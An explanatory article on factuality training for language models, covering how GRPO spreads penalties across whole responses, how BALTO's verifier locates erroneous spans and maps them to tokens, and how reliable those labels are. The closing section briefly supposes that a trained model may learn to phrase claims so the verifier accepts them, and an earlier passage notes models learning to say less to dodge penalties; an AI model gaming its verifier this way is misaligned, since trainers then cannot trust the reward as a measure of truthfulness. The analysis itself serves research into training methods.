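# Locating the error inside a false claim, and how much of the claim to penalise in factuality training

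## Why a mostly correct claim is hard to penalise

Factuality training aims to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. One common approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a checking procedure scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make text that scores well more probable and text that scores badly less probable. A false sentence usually contains a lot of true material, so it is hard to decide which words training should make less likely. Suppose a model reads a company's accounts and writes that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024". Revenue did decline that year, and only the figure is wrong.

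*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence to explain its training method, Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization, which would penalise only the figure. The standard algorithm is much cruder, because it lowers the probability of the entire answer containing the sentence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a figure like 11.4% usually takes several tokens. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and what it has written so far. A claim is a stretch of the response that asserts something checkable against evidence. During training, a second model, called the verifier, picks out the claims in a response and judges each one.

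### False according to what

In much of this work, the evidence is a document that a user supplies or a search system retrieves. A claim can contradict that document and still be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" misreports the document, even though the games did take place in Paris.

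Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a test set, ConFiQA, out of conflicts like this. In one item, the passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question is who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen. The answer faithful to the passage is Komšić, and "Charles III", the true answer, counts as the error. Li and colleagues train their models on ConFiQA, among other datasets, so their training penalises some true text.

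Papers define "hallucination" differently. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" when a model contradicts world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" when it contradicts its instructions, its context or its own earlier text. Bang and colleagues propose reserving "hallucination" for conflicts with the input or the training data, and treating factual accuracy as a separate problem. For a trainer, the practical questions are which texts the verifier compares and how it treats a claim that the document neither supports nor contradicts. BALTO counts such a claim as false, whereas the verifier in Li and Ng's *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025) gives a sentence 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither.

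### One score for every token

Policy-gradient methods use a score to change the model, which reinforcement learning calls a "policy" when treating it as a rule for choosing the next token. After the model writes a response, the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of that response more or less probable. The weight on each token is its advantage. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) explains that a positive advantage favours raising the token's probability and a negative one favours lowering it. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the size of the advantage also determines how strongly the trainer pushes that probability up or down.

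Where does the advantage come from? Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second network to estimate how well a response ought to score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without that network and compares the model's answers with one another. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each response a reward. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives the result to every token of the response:

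*advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

GRPO also stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the intended direction, but this does not change which way it was pushed.

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, the size that Li and colleagues use, three contain no false claim and receive a reward of 1, while five contain an error and receive 0. This is close to the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the financial benchmark FinLLM-Eval, where 34.6% of its responses were free of error before training. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each clean response gets 0.625 ÷ 0.484, about +1.29, and each flawed one gets −0.375 ÷ 0.484, about −0.77. If the revenue figure, "11.4%", is the only mistake in one of the five, every other word in that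 response also receives −0.77, including "revenue", "2024" and all the words in other paragraphs.

The same response would fare differently in a different group:

| Clean responses out of eight | Advantage of each clean response | Advantage of each flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

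In the top row all the rewards are equal, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Rane and colleagues use a version that sets a small minimum for the standard deviation. This makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from a prompt on which all eight responses fail. They also note that conventions for computing the standard deviation vary. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the variance would shrink all the numbers in the table by about 6%.

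The bottom row shows the opposite problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, and it mentions a proposal to drop the division. Li and colleagues argue that the penalty on a rare flawed response grows without limit as the model improves. This holds in their analysis, which lets the probability of a clean response get arbitrarily close to 1. In an actual group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the penalty cannot exceed 2.65, though that is still heavy for a whole response to receive because of one percentage.

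Giving partial credit doesn't solve the problem either. The trainer could reward the share of claims that are correct, one of the variants Li and colleagues compare, so that a response with nine correct claims out of ten scores 0.9. But if the group's mean is 0.95, that response still has a negative advantage, which applies to the nine correct claims as well as the false one.

### What happens to the correct words

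Li and colleagues bring out the damage by splitting the update in two. Write *A* for the negative advantage of a penalised response, and π for the probability that the model gives a token after everything that precedes it. The part of the update that comes from fact-bearing tokens is then proportional to

*A* × ( sum of ∇log π over the wrong tokens + sum of ∇log π over the correct factual tokens )

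where ∇log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more probable. Because *A* is negative, the update moves the parameters against both sums. Moving against the sum over the wrong tokens is the purpose of the exercise. Moving against the sum over the correct factual tokens makes the model less likely to write things that the document supports.

If a response has four wrong tokens and a hundred correct factual ones, the correct ones supply 25 of every 26 terms. Counting terms probably overstates their influence, because a token the model was almost certain to write has a small gradient, so its probability hardly changes. But models are often less certain of names, dates and figures, so these are the correct tokens that can lose the most probability.

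The effect of a penalty also depends on where in the sentence it falls, because each probability is conditional on the text before it. Penalising "11.4%" makes that figure less likely after "total revenue declined by", while penalising "total revenue" makes the model less likely to mention revenue at that point.

Rewarding the clean responses in the group, which contain much of the same correct text, may not fully offset the penalty on that text. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined this in mathematics training. They sampled eight answers to each problem from models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured how much the probability of the right answers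 rose. For some problems it hardly rose, and for others it fell. When they repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero, the gains were much larger, and several times larger for many of the problems that had fared worst.

The wrong answers to those worst-hit problems were partly correct. Of the two examples that Deng and colleagues print, one is nearly right and the other has the right result in the wrong format. Their theory also implies that a penalised token does more harm to a right answer when the model represents the two similarly. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools, and again links the harm to the resemblance between wrong and right responses. A financial summary with one wrong percentage is very close to a right answer, so there is good reason to expect the effect in factuality training,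 though the direct measurements come from small models and maths problems.

Penalties are still needed. Deng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the negative advantages removed throughout, and its average performance was 1.3% below that of ordinary GRPO.

### Few wrong words, many flawed responses

How lopsided the split is depends on how much of a flawed response is wrong. Li and colleagues measured this in a pilot study with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, where the model must answer questions from numerical evidence. Wrong tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%, which is between five and nine tokens in a 300-token answer. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight responses contained at least one response with an error, and groups with five or more flawed responses accounted for 76.6% of all the errors.

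Together with the table above, these numbers show a problem for GRPO. About three quarters of the errors are in groups where a flawed response receives an advantage of −0.77 or closer to zero, and exactly zero if the whole group fails. The largest penalties go to a single flawed response in an otherwise correct group. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, a response with six wrong tokens also scores the same as one that is entirely made up.

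The errors also cluster by prompt. If they fell at random at the benchmark's overall rate, all eight responses in a group would be clean in about two groups out of ten thousand. In the pilot, roughly one group in twenty was clean. So some questions are easy for the model, and it presumably gets others wrong nearly every time.

The pilot covers one small model on one benchmark full of figures, and the 94.7% in particular should not be generalised far. Li and colleagues found that 96.8% of FinLLM-Eval responses from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger commercial model, were free of error. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of groups of eight responses would contain a flawed one, even if errors were spread randomly. The low share of wrong tokens seems more likely to hold for stronger models, since there is no obvious reason their remaining mistakes would be longer, but the pilot does not test that.

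### Narrower penalties

Once the verifier has judged the revenue claim false, the trainer can penalise just that claim, or just the error within it, rather than the whole response. A whole-claim penalty applies to every token from "total" to "2024", while a precise penalty applies only to the erroneous span, the smallest stretch of words that makes the claim false (here, "11.4%"). Under the precise penalty, the claim's other tokens have an advantage of zero, so training pushes them neither up nor down. BALTO uses the precise penalty unless the verifier cannot reliably isolate the error, in which case it penalises the whole claim.

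Penalising the whole claim always covers the mistake, wherever it lies, but it brings back a small version of GRPO's problem because it penalises "total revenue declined by" as much as the wrong number. The precise penalty spares those words, but it misses the mistake if the verifier identifies the wrong words as the error.

Li and colleagues use the word "conservative" in two senses. They set the penalty "conservatively" by widening it to the whole claim, preferring to penalise some correct words rather than miss part of the error, so a conservative penalty is not a mild one. They also warn of "overly conservative" responses from a model that has learned to say less to avoid penalties. Conservative penalties may help to produce such a model. A trainer who penalises "total revenue" along with the figure is also teaching the model to leave revenue out, and in Li and colleagues' experiments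 whole-claim penalties did lead to less informative answers.

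## Deciding which words in a false claim are wrong

Li and colleagues define the erroneous span as the tokens "directly responsible for the factual error", such as a wrong name, number, date, attribute or relation, but this doesn't specify what makes a token responsible. A substitution test is more exact because it defines the erroneous span as the smallest part of the claim that someone could replace to make the claim true. *LaSEr-Edit* (2024), a method for editing only the faulty parts of a text, similarly requires its error-detecting model to return the smallest spans whose change or removal would bring the text into line with its source.

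The test works well when a single detail is wrong. If the accounts show that revenue fell by 9.8%, replacing "11.4%" with "9.8%" repairs the revenue claim. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the police investigate the electronics company Philips after it sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon. A faulty summary has the police investigating Amazon, so "Amazon" is the wrong entity and should be replaced with "Philips". The same summary mentions a "record number of sales". Nothing in the story supports "record", so it is a wrong attribute, and deleting it is enough. In another of the paper's examples, a summary dates the Apollo 11 moon landing to July 16, 1969, the launch date. Changing the date to July 20 fixes the error.

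The same is true of a relation when one word expresses it. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, discuss a summary in which the United States suspends talks with Russia that were meant "to broker a cessation of hostilities" in Syria. According to the source, the talks were meant to sustain an existing cessation. Replacing "broker" with "sustain" corrects the relation between the talks and the cessation.

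The replacement needs some limits, because adding "not" would make almost any false claim true. In *CECOR*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to correct false claims. They require each correction to be fluent, be fully supported by the evidence, remove every inconsistency and keep as much of the original content as possible. "Total revenue did not decline by 11.4%" fails the last requirement because it leaves out how much revenue fell.

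The "smallest" repair is also ambiguous. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 model responses in which annotators marked the words that the source contradicts or does not support. One response recommends a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". In the source, weeks 20 to 32 give good pictures and weeks 24 to 30 give the best ones. Changing "best" to "good" would repair the claim, and so would changing 20 to 24 and 32 to 30. Neither repair makes an unnecessary change, because correcting only one of the numbers would leave the range wrong. The first repair changes fewer words, but many readers would say that the model got the weeks wrong.

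The annotators marked all eleven words of the phrase. This fits a looser definition of a hallucinated span as any stretch of text that the context does not support, which *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also uses. A trainer who uses such spans will often penalise more text than the substitution test requires.

### One claim, several repairs

The revenue claim has one obvious repair only if the accounts rule out any other. The table lists five hypothetical sets of accounts and the smallest repairs possible under each.

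| What is in the accounts | What could change in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" |
|---|---|
| Revenue fell 9.8% in 2024, and 11.4% appears nowhere | the figure |
| Revenue fell 9.8% in 2024 and 11.4% in 2023 | the figure or the year |
| Revenue fell 9.8% in 2024, and operating costs fell 11.4% | the figure or "total revenue" |
| Revenue rose 11.4% in 2024 | "declined" |
| Revenue fell 9.8% in 2024, and a rival's fell 11.4% | the figure or the company |

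The claim in the last row does not name the company, which may be named in a heading or an earlier sentence. BALTO looks for the erroneous span only inside the false claim, so it could not mark the name even if the name were the real mistake.

Ties like these occur in real annotations. *RAGTruth* includes a response with the phrase "highest 75%" where the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%", an example that *LettuceDetect* (2025) reprints. Changing either "highest" to "lowest" or 75 to 25 would correct the phrase, and the annotation covers both words.

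Sometimes the user's question determines which words are wrong. If the user asked how much revenue fell in 2024, the question fixes the company, the measure and the year, so only the figure can be wrong. If the user asked in which year revenue fell by 11.4%, the year is wrong. A request to summarise the accounts fixes none of these details, so it doesn't determine which words are wrong.

Another way to choose is to find the word at which the claim became false. A language model writes from left to right, so given the accounts in the second row, it could still have finished the sentence truthfully after "11.4%" by writing "in 2023". The claim became false only at "2024", so by this method the year is the error, even though a reader who wanted the 2024 result would blame the figure.

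Whether training penalises the year or the figure affects what the model learns. A penalty on "2024" makes the model less likely to attach that year to the figure, which would discourage this particular falsehood. But only a penalty on the figure makes the model less likely to give the wrong figure when asked about 2024.

### BALTO's order of repair

BALTO prompts its verifier to copy the "minimal erroneous segment" of each false claim exactly from the response, but the prompt contains no rule for choosing between several possible segments. Li and colleagues set out an order of preference in a separate prompt, which they used to rewrite flawed responses. They then used the rewritten responses as training data for two of the methods they compare with BALTO: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of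 better and worse answers. The order is a clear example of a convention for breaking ties, although it doesn't determine BALTO's penalties.

After checking that the reported error is real, the rewriting model works down this list:

1. Replace only the wrong number, for example 17.96% with 12.08%.
2. If that produces a contradiction, such as a number that doesn't fit its subject, adjust the name of the subject or a qualifier.
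3. If a simple replacement breaks the grammar or the logic of the passage, reword the sentence or its immediate surroundings.
4. If the information is a complete fabrication that small edits cannot correct, or if correcting it would make the paragraph's logic collapse, delete the sentence.

Putting numbers first assumes the response is about the right thing but gives the wrong value. This is often reasonable in financial question answering, because the question usually names the company and period. It is less safe in an open-ended summary, where the model may have copied a true figure and attached it to the wrong subject.

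The order also doesn't break every tie. In the second row of the table, both candidates are numbers, and Li and colleagues' detection prompt explicitly counts dates as figures. Their rule, the "Minimal Change" principle, doesn't always favour the fewest changes either. In the ultrasound claim, it would change two numbers rather than the single word "best".

A trainer could add such an order to the prompt used to find the spans. The verifier would then probably choose more consistently between equally small repairs, but it would also be wrong whenever the assumption behind the order fails.

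### Errors with no separable wrong part

For some errors, the test returns the whole claim, a span that includes correct words, or nothing at all.

A completely invented claim is the simplest case, because the only repair is to delete it. If a response describes a lawsuit that appears nowhere in the source, changing a name or date won't make the claim true. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a test set from 1,150 inconsistent summaries, they discarded 64 because almost everything in them was made up, so marking individual errors would have been meaningless. Unsupported additions greatly outnumber contradictions in *RAGTruth*, but many are details inside an otherwise sound sentence, such as the name of a police officer whom the source leaves unnamed, and deleting the name repairs the claim. Li and colleagues' detection prompt puts both cases under "fabrication", so a trainer can't tell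 from that label alone whether the error is confined to a smaller span.

Wrong causal links can also leave very little to mark. Cattan and colleagues discuss a summary about "a man who died of measles". According to the source, the man died and had measles, but doctors had not established that measles killed him. The test gives an answer here, because changing "of" to "with" makes the phrase true. But "of" is wrong only because it links two correct words, "died" and "measles", as effect and cause. If a response puts the cause and the effect in separate sentences ("The factory closed. Revenue fell by a tenth."), there is no linking word to replace.

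A phrase can also be right in one role and wrong in another. In the Apollo example, the summary describes Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as "both 39 years old", when Armstrong was 38. The number is right for Aldrin, but the repair still has to replace "both 39" with something like "38 and 39", so the erroneous span contains a correct number. Cattan and colleagues measured how often truth and error mix in this way. They broke texts into the smallest relations between an action or event and its participants, such as who died and what someone died of. For 27% of the actions and events, the source supported some of these relations but not others.

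Errors may also depend on each other. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, show a response about two American laws, the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). In the response, FEHA covers employers with four to fifteen employees and the ADA covers those with twenty or more. In the source passage, the ADA covers employers with four to fifteen employees, while FEHA "affects more employees". Yamada and Arase treat "twenty" as the hallucinated word. But the statement about FEHA is also wrong, and the smallest way to fix it is to change the name to ADA. Repairing each half separately gives the ADA's threshold twice and leaves FEHA out. Zhu and colleagues use "unmaskable" for errors that are hard to fix by blanking out and refilling one phrase, such as several names replaced together or a rewording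 that changes the order of events. They argue that earlier correction methods wrongly assume that each error can be corrected independently.

Two claims can conflict even when each has support. Suppose a company restated its 2023 costs, and its accounts contain both the old total and the new one. A response that uses the old total in one paragraph and the new one in another contradicts itself, but each claim matches something in the accounts. BALTO's verifier looks for claims it can check independently, so it could pass both, leaving no false claim to search for an erroneous span.

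Implied claims raise a similar problem. "The company met its target this time" suggests that it missed the target before. If it had never missed it, "this time" is misleading even though the stated fact is true. Li and colleagues list implicit claims, long chains of reasoning and ambiguous evidence among the likely sources of error in their verifier's labels.

When a claim misleads by omission, it may contain no wrong words to mark. If a drug helped only patients under 40, "the drug reduced symptoms" is misleading, but fixing it requires adding words rather than replacing them. A trainer can't treat every omission as an error, though, because a summary has to leave things out. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four large models from 2024 and found that they often reported missing details as inconsistencies, even when told to check only the facts in the summary. In a manual review of 100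 false alarms from each model, this was one of the two most common types. The other was failing to see that a fact followed from the text.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues conclude that spans cannot represent every error, so they describe errors in ordinary sentences instead. In one of their examples, a claim says a company was "ordered by the police to cease operations", when the police let it continue. Highlighting the whole phrase could suggest that the police were not involved. This objection is weaker against BALTO, whose verifier can list several separate pieces and so leave out "by the police". Their argument is stronger for omissions and for errors spread across several statements. Descriptions suit evaluation, where a person or a model reads them, but a trainer who wants to penalise particular tokens must still work out from each description which words are wrong.

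### When the verifier finds nothing smaller

BALTO penalises the whole claim when the verifier cannot reliably isolate the error. This can happen when the claim has no smaller erroneous span, as with the invented lawsuit. It can also happen when the verifier misses a smaller span, perhaps because the correct figure is in a distant table. Both cases get the same label, so a record of the penalties wouldn't show which had happened.

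When a verifier can't narrow the error to a few words, it may have missed the wrong span, or no smaller span may exist. If a person or another model can make the claim true by changing a few words, the verifier missed a span. Failed repairs are weaker evidence that no such span exists, since the next person to try might succeed. The distinction matters for anyone trying to improve the system, because a better verifier would help only in the first case. What to penalise in each case is a separate decision.

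### How far people agree on the wrong words

If careful readers often mark different words, a verifier cannot match all of them. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked each response in *RAGTruth*. They were consistent on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, and responses on which they differed considerably received a third review. Niu and colleagues don't explain how much two spans had to overlap to count as consistent, and the rates aren't corrected for chance agreement.

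Chance matters a great deal when errors are rare. If two annotators each marked 3% of the words at random, they would still give about 94% of the words the same label, mostly by leaving them unmarked. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Cattan and colleagues cite a kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, of 0.35 for CLIFF, a dataset of news summaries whose annotators marked individual tokens, and 0.58 for an earlier study that labelled whole sentences. Their own method reached 0.72 on a sample of CLIFF's summaries, 0.67 on answers from search engines and about 0.78 on biographies. A program divided each text into small question-and-answer pairs, such as "How someone died? from measles", and three trained crowd workers judged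 whether the source supported each pair, so they didn't have to decide where an error began or ended. The higher agreement suggests that people can judge small units fairly reliably when the units are chosen for them, but it doesn't show that they would draw the same boundaries.

The same limit applies to the test set that Peisakhovsky and colleagues built. Their annotators reviewed possible errors that a language model had suggested. On 150 examples that two people checked, the two agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. These figures leave out the hardest cases, because the researchers removed 181 examples in which the annotators could not decide whether a suggestion was an error.

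Annotators sometimes disagree about spans because they disagree about whether the text is wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) had annotators label whole sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and labels that two annotators agreed on were right 89% of the time. CLIFF's annotators also missed errors. Cattan and colleagues found ten summaries that CLIFF counted as fully supported but their own workers did not, and closer inspection showed that seven contained unsupported material.

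Mu-SHROOM, a shared task in which research teams competed to find hallucinated spans in 14 languages, kept the annotators' disagreement in its labels. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) present the task in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, and *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), which describes one of the competing systems, explains the labels. A span gets a "soft" label if at least one annotator marks it and a "hard" label if more than half do. Suppose five annotators respectively mark "11.4%", "by 11.4%", "declined by 11.4%", "11.4% in 2024" and "2024" in the revenue claim. Only "11.4%" gets a hard label, with four votes. "By" and "2024", with two votes each, and "declined" and "in", with one each, get only soft labels.

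Mu-SHROOM scores hard labels by dividing the number of characters that the predicted and annotated spans share by the number that either span covers. If the annotated span is "11.4%" and a system predicts "by 11.4%", it scores 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63, because it included one extra word and a space. Peisakhovsky and colleagues criticise character-overlap measures for this sensitivity to small shifts.

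For training, a slightly wide span does little harm, since the trainer penalises "by" along with the wrong figure. Choosing "2024" when the figure is wrong is much worse, because the error then goes unpenalised. The agreement rates above don't separate differences in span width from differences over which part is wrong, so they can't show how often people would choose different words to penalise. *Scarecrow*, the annotation scheme in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), favours specific spans because a researcher can widen a narrow span later but cannot recover a narrow span from a wide one. Widening can fix a span that is too narrow, but not one that marks the wrong part of the claim.

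## Having a verifier quote the wrong words and mapping them to tokens

During training, BALTO's verifier is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger relative of the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues mainly train. In a single call, it receives the user's question, the reference documents and one response, and returns a list of claims with a verdict on each, plus the wrong words in every claim it judges false. A program then has to find those words in the response and work out which tokens they occupy, because the trainer can only change the probability of tokens.

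### One call for verdicts and spans

The verifier first extracts every sentence that gives information, such as a figure or date, a person or place, or a link between cause and effect. For each sentence, it looks up the corresponding passage in the documents and compares the two. It marks the sentence correct only if the sentence "aligns perfectly" with the documents, and incorrect if the sentence misstates the passage or no such passage exists. Finally, it copies the smallest wrong segment of each incorrect sentence into a field called error_spans.

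Each entry in that field must be an unbroken stretch of the response, so the verifier lists wrong words separately when they are not next to each other. For example, if a response swaps two figures and reads "Alpha earned $5 million and Beta earned $3 million", the verifier can list "$5 million" and "$3 million" and leave out the words between them.

If the accounts put the fall in revenue at 9.8%, the verifier's output for the revenue claim might look like this:

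| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| claim_text | Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024. |
| source_text | Revenue fell 9.8% in 2024. |
| analysis | The accounts give a decline of 9.8%, so the figure does not match. |
| error_type | conflict |
| judgment_result | Incorrect |
| error_spans | "11.4%" |

The order of the fields matters. The verifier copies out the correct figure and explains the mismatch before it picks the wrong words, which should help it identify them. But it also gives its verdict before it looks for the error, so if it calls a true claim incorrect, it still has to name some of the words as wrong.

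The analysis may also involve arithmetic. If the accounts give revenue of $500 million for 2023 and $451 million for 2024 but no percentage, the verifier has to calculate that revenue fell by 9.8% before it can reject the claimed 11.4%. A mistake in that calculation would produce a wrong verdict even though the verifier had found the right passage.

### Finding the quoted words

The entries in error_spans contain text but no positions, so BALTO has to search the response for them. It first looks for the exact string, but won't find it if the verifier tidied up the text while copying it. For example, the response may have Markdown asterisks around "11.4%" to make it bold, and the verifier may quote "by 11.4%" without them. If the exact search fails, BALTO searches again, ignoring Markdown symbols, whitespace and punctuation.

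Looser matching can find the wrong text. If a program drops all punctuation, "11.4%" becomes "114", which also matches "1.14%" and the number in "114 stores". Because the program tries an exact search first, a wrong match could only occur when the verifier had copied the text imperfectly. It is also less likely when the program searches a single claim, which contains few other numbers.

Repeated words are harder to handle. In "margins were 5% in 2023 and 5% in 2024", the second figure may be wrong and the first right, but the shortest quotation, "5%", matches both. The verifier could quote "5% in 2024" to show which one it means, but the trainer would then penalise a correct year as well. Asking for character positions would remove the ambiguity in principle, but language models are poor at counting characters. It might be better for the verifier to give a few neighbouring words in a separate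 field, which the program would use to find the error but leave out of the penalty.

### From characters to tokens

Once BALTO has located the wrong characters, it finds the tokens that contain them. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can usually give the start and end position of each token. In the revenue claim, "11.4%" occupies characters 27 to 31, so the tokens that cover those characters make up the erroneous span. A token can extend past the end of the wrong text, for instance if the tokenizer joins a percent sign to the bracket after it, but penalising the extra bracket does little harm.

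The alignment works only if the tokenizer splits the text the way the model did when writing it. A model can write "revenue" as one token or as "rev" followed by "enue", and the text reads the same. Re-encoding the finished text gives the tokenizer's standard split, which may differ from the model's.

Suppose the model wrote "revenue fell" as three tokens, "rev", "enue" and "fell", but the tokenizer's standard split has only two, "revenue" and "fell". If revenue rose, "fell" is the error. It is the second token in the standard split but the third in the model's sequence, so a trainer who copied the labels across by position would penalise "enue". Every later label in the response would also be off by one token. The labels have to go on the tokens the model wrote, because training adjusts the probabilities of those tokens.

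When the two sequences differ, BALTO uses prefix decoding. It turns the model's first token back into text, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on. Each token covers whatever characters it added:

| Tokens decoded | Text | Length in characters | Characters covered by the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rev | 3 | 1–3 |
| 2 | revenue | 7 | 4–7 |
| 3 | revenue fell | 12 | 8–12, including the space |

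The wrong word, "fell", takes up characters 9 to 12, so the label goes on the third token. Decoding every prefix is slower than encoding the text once, especially for long responses, so there is good reason to do it only when the sequences differ.

### Labelling the revenue claim

BALTO labels tokens in an erroneous span −1, tokens in a claim judged correct +1, and all other tokens 0. The tokens labelled 0 include text outside checkable claims and the correct words in a false claim.

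Suppose a response reads, "Here is a summary. Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024. Operating costs fell by 3%." The accounts support the statement about costs. In this example, the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, treats punctuation marks as separate tokens and attaches spaces to neighbouring text.

| Text | Tokens | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Here is a summary. | 5 | 0 | No checkable claim |
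| Total revenue declined by | 4 | 0 | Correct words in a false claim |
| 11.4% | 5 | −1 | Erroneous span |
| in 2024. | 6 | 0 | Correct words in a false claim |
| Operating costs fell by 3%. | 7 | +1 | Supported claim |

If the verifier could not isolate the figure, the fallback would put −1 on all fifteen tokens of the revenue sentence instead of on five. RLFH, the method in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), also converts feedback on statements into token-level rewards. However, Li and colleagues note that such methods typically apply the feedback to the whole statement.

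Even the precise label can cover correct tokens. If revenue had really fallen by 11.8%, only the "4" in "11.4%" would be wrong, but the verifier would probably quote the whole figure, and the trainer would penalise the leading "11." as well. The true figure begins with the same tokens, so the penalty would make it less likely too. A program could compare the two numbers and mark only the digits from the first difference onwards. However, the verifier would then have to supply the correct figure in a form the program could read, and many errors have no single correct value to compare with.

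Claims can also overlap. The sentence "Revenue fell by 11.4% in 2024, its third annual decline" contains one claim about the size of the fall and another about the run of declines. If the verifier rejects the first and accepts the second, some tokens may get −1 from one claim and +1 from the other, in which case BALTO keeps the −1.

This rule prevents the trainer from rewarding a wrong figure just because the figure also appears in the text of a true claim. But it also means one mistaken rejection outweighs any number of correct acceptances of the same words.

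### How often the verifier is right

Li and colleagues checked the verifier against human judgments on 90 samples. Precision is the share of the verifier's output that was correct, and recall is the share of what it should have found that it found.

| Stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims false | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the error | 94.6% | 89.8% |

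The last row covers only false claims that the verifier correctly identified. When the verifier rejects a true claim, there is no error to locate, so none of the words it quotes should be penalised.

Li and colleagues do not combine these figures, but multiplying the precision of judgment by the precision of localisation gives a rough estimate of 0.77 (0.813 × 0.946). Out of 100 claims that the verifier judges false, about 77 would be false with the right words marked, about 4 would be false with the wrong words marked, and about 19 would be true. This estimate treats the localisation score as a share of claims, although one claim can contain several spans.

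So wrong verdicts cause many more bad penalties than misplaced spans do. Perfect verdicts would raise the 0.77 to 0.95, and perfect localisation only to 0.81.

With only 90 samples, the figures could easily be off by several points. If judgment precision were calculated from 90 independent verdicts, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 89%. Even at 89%, wrong verdicts would outnumber misplaced spans by about two to one.

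The localisation score is higher than the 78.8% of spans on which *RAGTruth*'s annotators were consistent, but the two figures measure different things. The localisation score covers only the false claims that the verifier correctly identifies, which are probably the clearer ones. It also compares the verifier with one set of human labels, so it doesn't measure how often another reader would have marked different words.

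Errors can also go unpenalised. If the verifier overlooks false claims as often as it overlooks claims in general, BALTO would penalise about 74% of errors (the product of the recall figures, 0.888 × 0.924 × 0.898). The treatment of the rest depends on the stage at which the verifier missed them. About 11 errors in 100 would be in claims it never extracted, and their tokens would get 0 unless they also belonged to another claim. Around 8 would be in claims it correctly judged false but without finding the wrong words, and those words would usually get 0 as well.

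The remaining 7 or so would be in claims that the verifier judged correct, so the wrong words would get +1. BALTO gives such tokens a positive advantage only if it has found an error elsewhere in the response. In those responses, training would make the undetected falsehood more likely.

### Why true claims get rejected

The prompt's strict standard probably explains some of the false alarms. A response that rounds 9.8% to "about 10%" is accurate enough for most readers but does not align perfectly with the accounts. A statement that follows from the documents without appearing in them may also fail, as often happened with the models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested.

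The precision of the verdicts also depends on how many claims are false. Suppose that a fifth of the claims in the human check were false. A precision of 81.3% would then mean that the verifier rejected about 5% of the true claims. If training later cut the share of false claims to a twentieth, and the verifier still rejected 5% of the true ones, more than half of the claims it judged false would be true, and most penalties would fall on correct text.

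The false-alarm rate probably doesn't stay fixed like this. After BALTO training, the language model used for evaluation judged no claim false in 98.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses on *RAGTruth*. That would be very unlikely if the evaluator rejected one true claim in twenty. The rate may have been lower on *RAGTruth* from the start, or Qwen3-8B may have learned to phrase claims in ways the verifier accepts, for instance by staying close to the documents' wording. That would reduce false alarms but could also teach the model to avoid sound inferences.

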